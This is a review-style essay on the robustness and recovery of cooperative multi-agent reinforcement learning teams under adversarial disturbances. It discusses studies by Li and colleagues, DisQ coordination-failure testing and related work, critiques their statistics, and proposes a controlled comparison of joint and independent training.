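In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured clean return, attacked return and recovery for the same teams. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO (a relative of MAPPO for teams of dissimilar agents) on 18 tasks: six with a pair of robot hands, six with small quadrotors, three in traffic control and three in voltage control for a power network.

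Six kinds of disturbance affected observations or actions:

| | Random | Worst case for one step | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise | The change that alters the policy's output most | An adversary trained to choose false observations |
| Actions | Random actions | The action with the lowest critic value, or the least likely action if the critic cannot rank actions | An adversary trained to lower the reward |

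Li and colleagues applied each of these in two ways, weakly to all agents and more strongly to one agent, which gives 12 disturbances. For the thirteenth, they varied properties of the environment, such as mass and speed, and kept the worst of 50 trials.

The study reports 82,620 experiments, counting each evaluation as one experiment. Combining 5 random seeds, 18 tasks and 34 training configurations gives about 3,060 trained teams, each evaluated in 27 tests (one clean, 13 for robustness and 13 for recovery).

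Li and colleagues measured recovery by starting a new episode in the state that a disturbance had produced and letting the team act without further interference. Two quadrotor tasks show how recovery differs from robustness. In one, observation noise kept the aircraft from holding their positions, but they flew to their goals normally once it stopped. In the other, the aircraft coped with more and larger obstacles but failed the recovery test. That test started them unusually close to the goal, so they accelerated too hard and overshot.

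This test of recovery favours teams that resist disturbance, because they start from less disturbed states. A fairer comparison would start every team from the same set of disturbed states. The test also applies only once the adversary has left, so it does not measure how a team copes with a permanently compromised member.

Teams with a higher clean return generally did better under mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more damaging. Training a team for a higher clean return can therefore partly protect it against small sensor errors, but developers cannot expect it to protect against a strong adversary.

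MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO did not differ significantly in overall robustness. MADDPG withstood disturbed actions better, and the other two withstood disturbed observations better. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to their centralised critics, but MADDPG has a centralised critic too. They more plausibly attribute MADDPG's advantage to the noise it adds to its actions throughout training, which gets its agents used to teammates whose actions deviate slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the one-step action attack used the critic against MADDPG but chose the least likely action against the other two.

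### Whether robustness to one disturbance carries over

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness to disturbances in observations, actions or the environment does not generalise from one of these to another. It also does not generalise between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. They compared results for each pair of disturbances and found significantly lower correlations between categories than within them.

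That is weaker than their statement that the categories are "uncorrelated", since a lower correlation can still be above zero. The statistics may also overstate the certainty, because the test for categories appears to use 156 correlations, while thirteen disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs. This suggests that the test counted each pair twice. The difference between one agent and all agents was only modestly significant, so it might not remain significant after a correction.

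WALL resisted the Wolfpack attack it had trained on but mostly failed under the interaction-breaking attack. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also found that it matters how an attack corrupts observations during training. Teams trained with the usual version of IBAL, which blanks out what agents see of the other group, won 88.4% of battles on 8m with one unit disabled. Teams trained with FGSM changes to the same parts of the observations won 38.5%. On MMM the gap was smaller, at 88.7% against 77.6%.

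### How much ordinary training choices matter

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a training setting affected results more than changing the algorithm. Li and colleagues found that three changes generally helped: a higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor, more exploration for MAPPO and HAPPO, and Leaky ReLU, an activation function that still passes a small signal when its input is negative. Two common techniques generally hurt: PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets, and generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends reward estimates over different time spans.

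With the best settings for each task, clean return improved by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and recovery by 60.3%. These gains are probably overstated because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they reported. The benefit they found from early stopping has a similar problem, because they saved the version of each team with the best combined score for clean return, robustness and recovery, then compared it with the final version on those scores. The saved version was therefore unlikely to score worse.

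The recommendations may not combine well either. Li and colleagues found that Leaky ReLU and switching off GAE each helped on their own but contributed negatively in combination with the other settings.

Tuning also improved teams that already had a special defence, raising the robustness of teams trained with ERNIE by 65.8%. This figure compares tuned with untuned ERNIE, so it does not show whether the defence or the tuning contributes more. But it does mean that a new defence can appear to work merely because its developers tuned it more carefully than the methods they compared it with.

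### Testing for failures without an attacker

A team can also fail when nobody interferes, if it starts from a situation that its agents have not learned to handle together. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for finding such starting states. Their method, DisQ, applies to agents that each estimate the team's future reward. If one agent expects 100 and another expects 20 from the same state, at least one of them is wrong, and they may be planning for different outcomes. DisQ measures the disagreement as

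D(s) = Σ | max Q_i(o_i, a_i) − max Q_j(o_j, a_j) |, summed over all pairs of agents

where o_i and o_j are the agents' observations in state s. It runs an episode only if D(s) exceeds a threshold, normally set so that about one starting state in ten qualifies. Checking a state takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four simple environments, with starting states that they either drew at random or improved with a genetic algorithm. They counted an episode as a failure if its return was among the lowest 5% in random tests. The table shows results for agents with separate networks on a task in which one agent must tell another which landmark to approach.

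| Choice of starting states | Episodes run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

Average return can hide failures, and the clearest example comes from a coin-collecting game in which the agents shared one network. In the states chosen by the genetic algorithm with DisQ, the average return was higher than in random tests (27.55 against 21.41), but so was the failure rate (25.0% against 8.6%). These states led to more very good episodes as well as more very bad ones, so a developer who looked only at the average would have thought them easier. DisQ was not the only cause, because the genetic algorithm alone had a similar effect.

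DisQ does not always help. When three agents sharing one network had to cover three landmarks, the genetic algorithm found failures in 20.7% of episodes without DisQ and 5.9% with it. In a zombie-fighting game, DisQ made no useful difference because the starting positions hardly affected the outcome. Between 63% and 85% of the failures in that game involved no large disagreement at any step.

A low return may come from one agent playing badly rather than from a failure of coordination. In the two-agent landmark task with separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. Failures were therefore linked to poor coordination, but just over half of them involved no collision.

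Gross and colleagues call agents that share a network "centralised", but each agent still estimates values from its own observation, so there is no joint value function. DisQ would not work unchanged on VDN or QMIX, because an individual agent's value in those methods is not a separate forecast of the team's reward.

### Joint and independent training under the same attack

None of these tests shows whether a joint value function makes a team more vulnerable. Finding out would require attacking teams that differ only in whether they trained with one, for example by comparing QMIX with independent Q-learning, or MAPPO with independent PPO (IPPO). No adequate comparison of either pair seems to be available.

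The closest results mostly compare one joint value function with another. In their 2022 tests, Guo and colleagues used FGSM to change every agent's observations by up to 0.05. The table gives the percentage of battles won.

| Map | QMIX, no attack | QMIX, attacked | MAPPO, no attack | MAPPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 96.9 | 9.4 | 100 | 65.6 |
| 11m | 100 | 0 | 100 | 31.3 |

Because QMIX and MAPPO agents use networks with the same structure in battle, Guo and colleagues suggest that the mixer or critic may explain the difference. But QMIX agents learn action values and MAPPO agents learn action probabilities, so the same attack may affect them differently for reasons unrelated to centralised training. MAPPO's advantage also disappeared in the other tests. When Guo and colleagues reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards during training, both algorithms produced teams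 that never won.

Andam and colleagues found that their observation-only attack harmed QMIX and MAPPO almost equally in foraging, but harmed QMIX more in StarCraft when the perturbations were large. BLAST's backdoor was also somewhat less effective against MAPPO than against QMIX and VDN. All of these teams had a joint value function.

Evidence on independent learners is limited. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, trained IPPO agents to track moving targets, with observers guiding drones. The average reward was 125 with the usual teammates and 129 when an unfamiliar agent, trained by a different algorithm, replaced one of them. The standard deviations were above 140, so even a substantial loss could have gone unnoticed. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO agents avoid relying on particular habits because their teammates keep changing during training. The study did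 not test a hostile replacement or MAPPO agents, which also learn beside changing teammates.

In the RADAR experiments, training with a joint value function made teams more robust than independent learning did. However, both sets of teams had trained against adversaries, so the result does not show which method leaves a team more vulnerable when it trains without them.

### A controlled experiment

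MAPPO and IPPO make the cleanest comparison because the deployed agents can be identical and only the critic's input during training needs to differ. IPPO agents usually share their networks, which Amato counts as a form of centralised training, so the experiment should train both algorithms with and without sharing. For value-based methods, it should compare independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX. VDN differs from independent Q-learning only in summing the agents' values, while QMIX also adds a mixing network and state information.

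The researchers should then make four measurements on every team:

1. *Loss of a member.* Disable one agent, to measure how much the team needs it when nobody is hostile.
2. *Reliance on teammates.* Freeze the team and train a new adversary to control one agent, without access to any of the team's value functions.
3. *Reading a value function.* Give the adversary a joint value function as well, and measure the extra damage. Independent teams have none to steal, so the researchers should fit a new one to recorded play for every team.
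4. *Corruption during training.* Train new teams while one agent supplies the same false observations in each.

If performance fell equally for MAPPO and IPPO teams in the second test, the critic would probably not be the cause of their reliance on teammates. The tasks should include some like the climbing game, where one agent's deviation from the best joint action brings a large penalty, and others where it does not. The comparison should also include an algorithm such as Pareto-AC, which assumes that teammates will cooperate.

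Comparing only teams with equal clean returns would avoid confusing skill with robustness, but it could also remove the effect under study. A joint value function may make a team vulnerable by leading it to a more rewarding but riskier plan. Researchers should report results for all teams as well as for matched ones.

Most of these experiments use five training runs per method, which is probably too few. Suppose that win rates under attack vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

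2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/10)² ≈ 16 runs per method

With five training runs, a comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. Playing more battles with the same five teams would not solve this, because the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs. Lyu and colleagues found that runs with a centralised critic varied more than others in some navigation tasks, so tests of teams trained with one may need even more runs.

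### Why the attacker must know the defence

A defence can defeat an existing attack without removing the weakness behind it. For example, a team might learn to ignore a compromised agent that moves away from the group. An adversary who knew this could keep the agent close and use it to block its teammates. The team would pass a test with the original attack but still be vulnerable.

A fair test therefore freezes the defended team and trains a new adversary against it. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) ran this test on EIR-MAPPO, the method in which agents form beliefs about whether their teammates are compromised. The adversary could control any agent and learned a worst-case policy. EIR-MAPPO still earned close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three environments, and matched an ideal defence that knows which agents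 are compromised. But Li and colleagues note that EIR-MAPPO remains vulnerable to false observations.

A single new adversary may miss a weakness, so researchers should train several from different starting points and with different objectives, and report the worst result. They should also try attacks developed against undefended teams. If one of these does more harm than an attack trained against the defended team, the new adversary has probably not learned properly. The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be below the team's true average under that attack, so researchers should repeat the most damaging attack on fresh episodes.

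A mathematical guarantee does not depend on finding the best attack, but it may only ensure that an agent chooses consistently, even if its choices are poor. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* also measured the certified radius, the size of perturbation up to which an agent's choice should not change. The method with the largest radius, 0.207, succeeded less than 60% of the time even without an attack. The best adversarially trained agents had a radius of 0.141 and succeeded 95.0% of the time.

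### From StarCraft to traffic, power and robots

Even a good result on SMAC may not hold elsewhere, because some training choices have opposite effects in different tasks. Li and colleagues trained MAPPO with and without shared networks on standard benchmarks. These are average rewards without an attack:

| Task | With sharing | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 3m | 18.62 | 11.58 |
| SMAC, 2s3z | 28.74 | 25.21 |
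| Particle world, covering landmarks | −27.56 | −27.25 |
| Simulated robot, Ant | 12,256 | 17,261 |
| Simulated robot, HalfCheetah | 19,273 | 28,280 |

Sharing helped in SMAC, made little difference in the particle world, and clearly hurt performance when the agents controlled different joints of a robot. A developer who used sharing for the robot because it works in SMAC would have a worse team even without an adversary.

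SMAC battles also magnify small losses, because the two sides are often evenly matched and the result is a win or a defeat. A power network instead has to keep its voltage within limits continuously, so the time spent outside those limits would be a more useful measure of an attack than a win rate. How much harm one faulty controller does would depend on whether others can compensate.

The study by Li and colleagues is closer to these uses than SMAC is, but its "real-world environments" are simulators based on real robots or real data. The traffic evidence is further from practice than that label suggests. The researchers left out the task based on Monaco's road network because its junctions differ too much from one another, leaving only an artificial grid of 25 junctions and two tasks in which a line of cars adjusts its speed.

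The voltage tasks had between 6 and 38 controllers and included disturbances such as changes of up to 30% in solar output. Results from these tasks are better evidence about power networks than StarCraft results are, although an operator would still have to test the controllers on a model of the actual network. The AMI experiment shows that one hostile member can mislead a team of physical robots, but it involved ten small robots with a single simple task.
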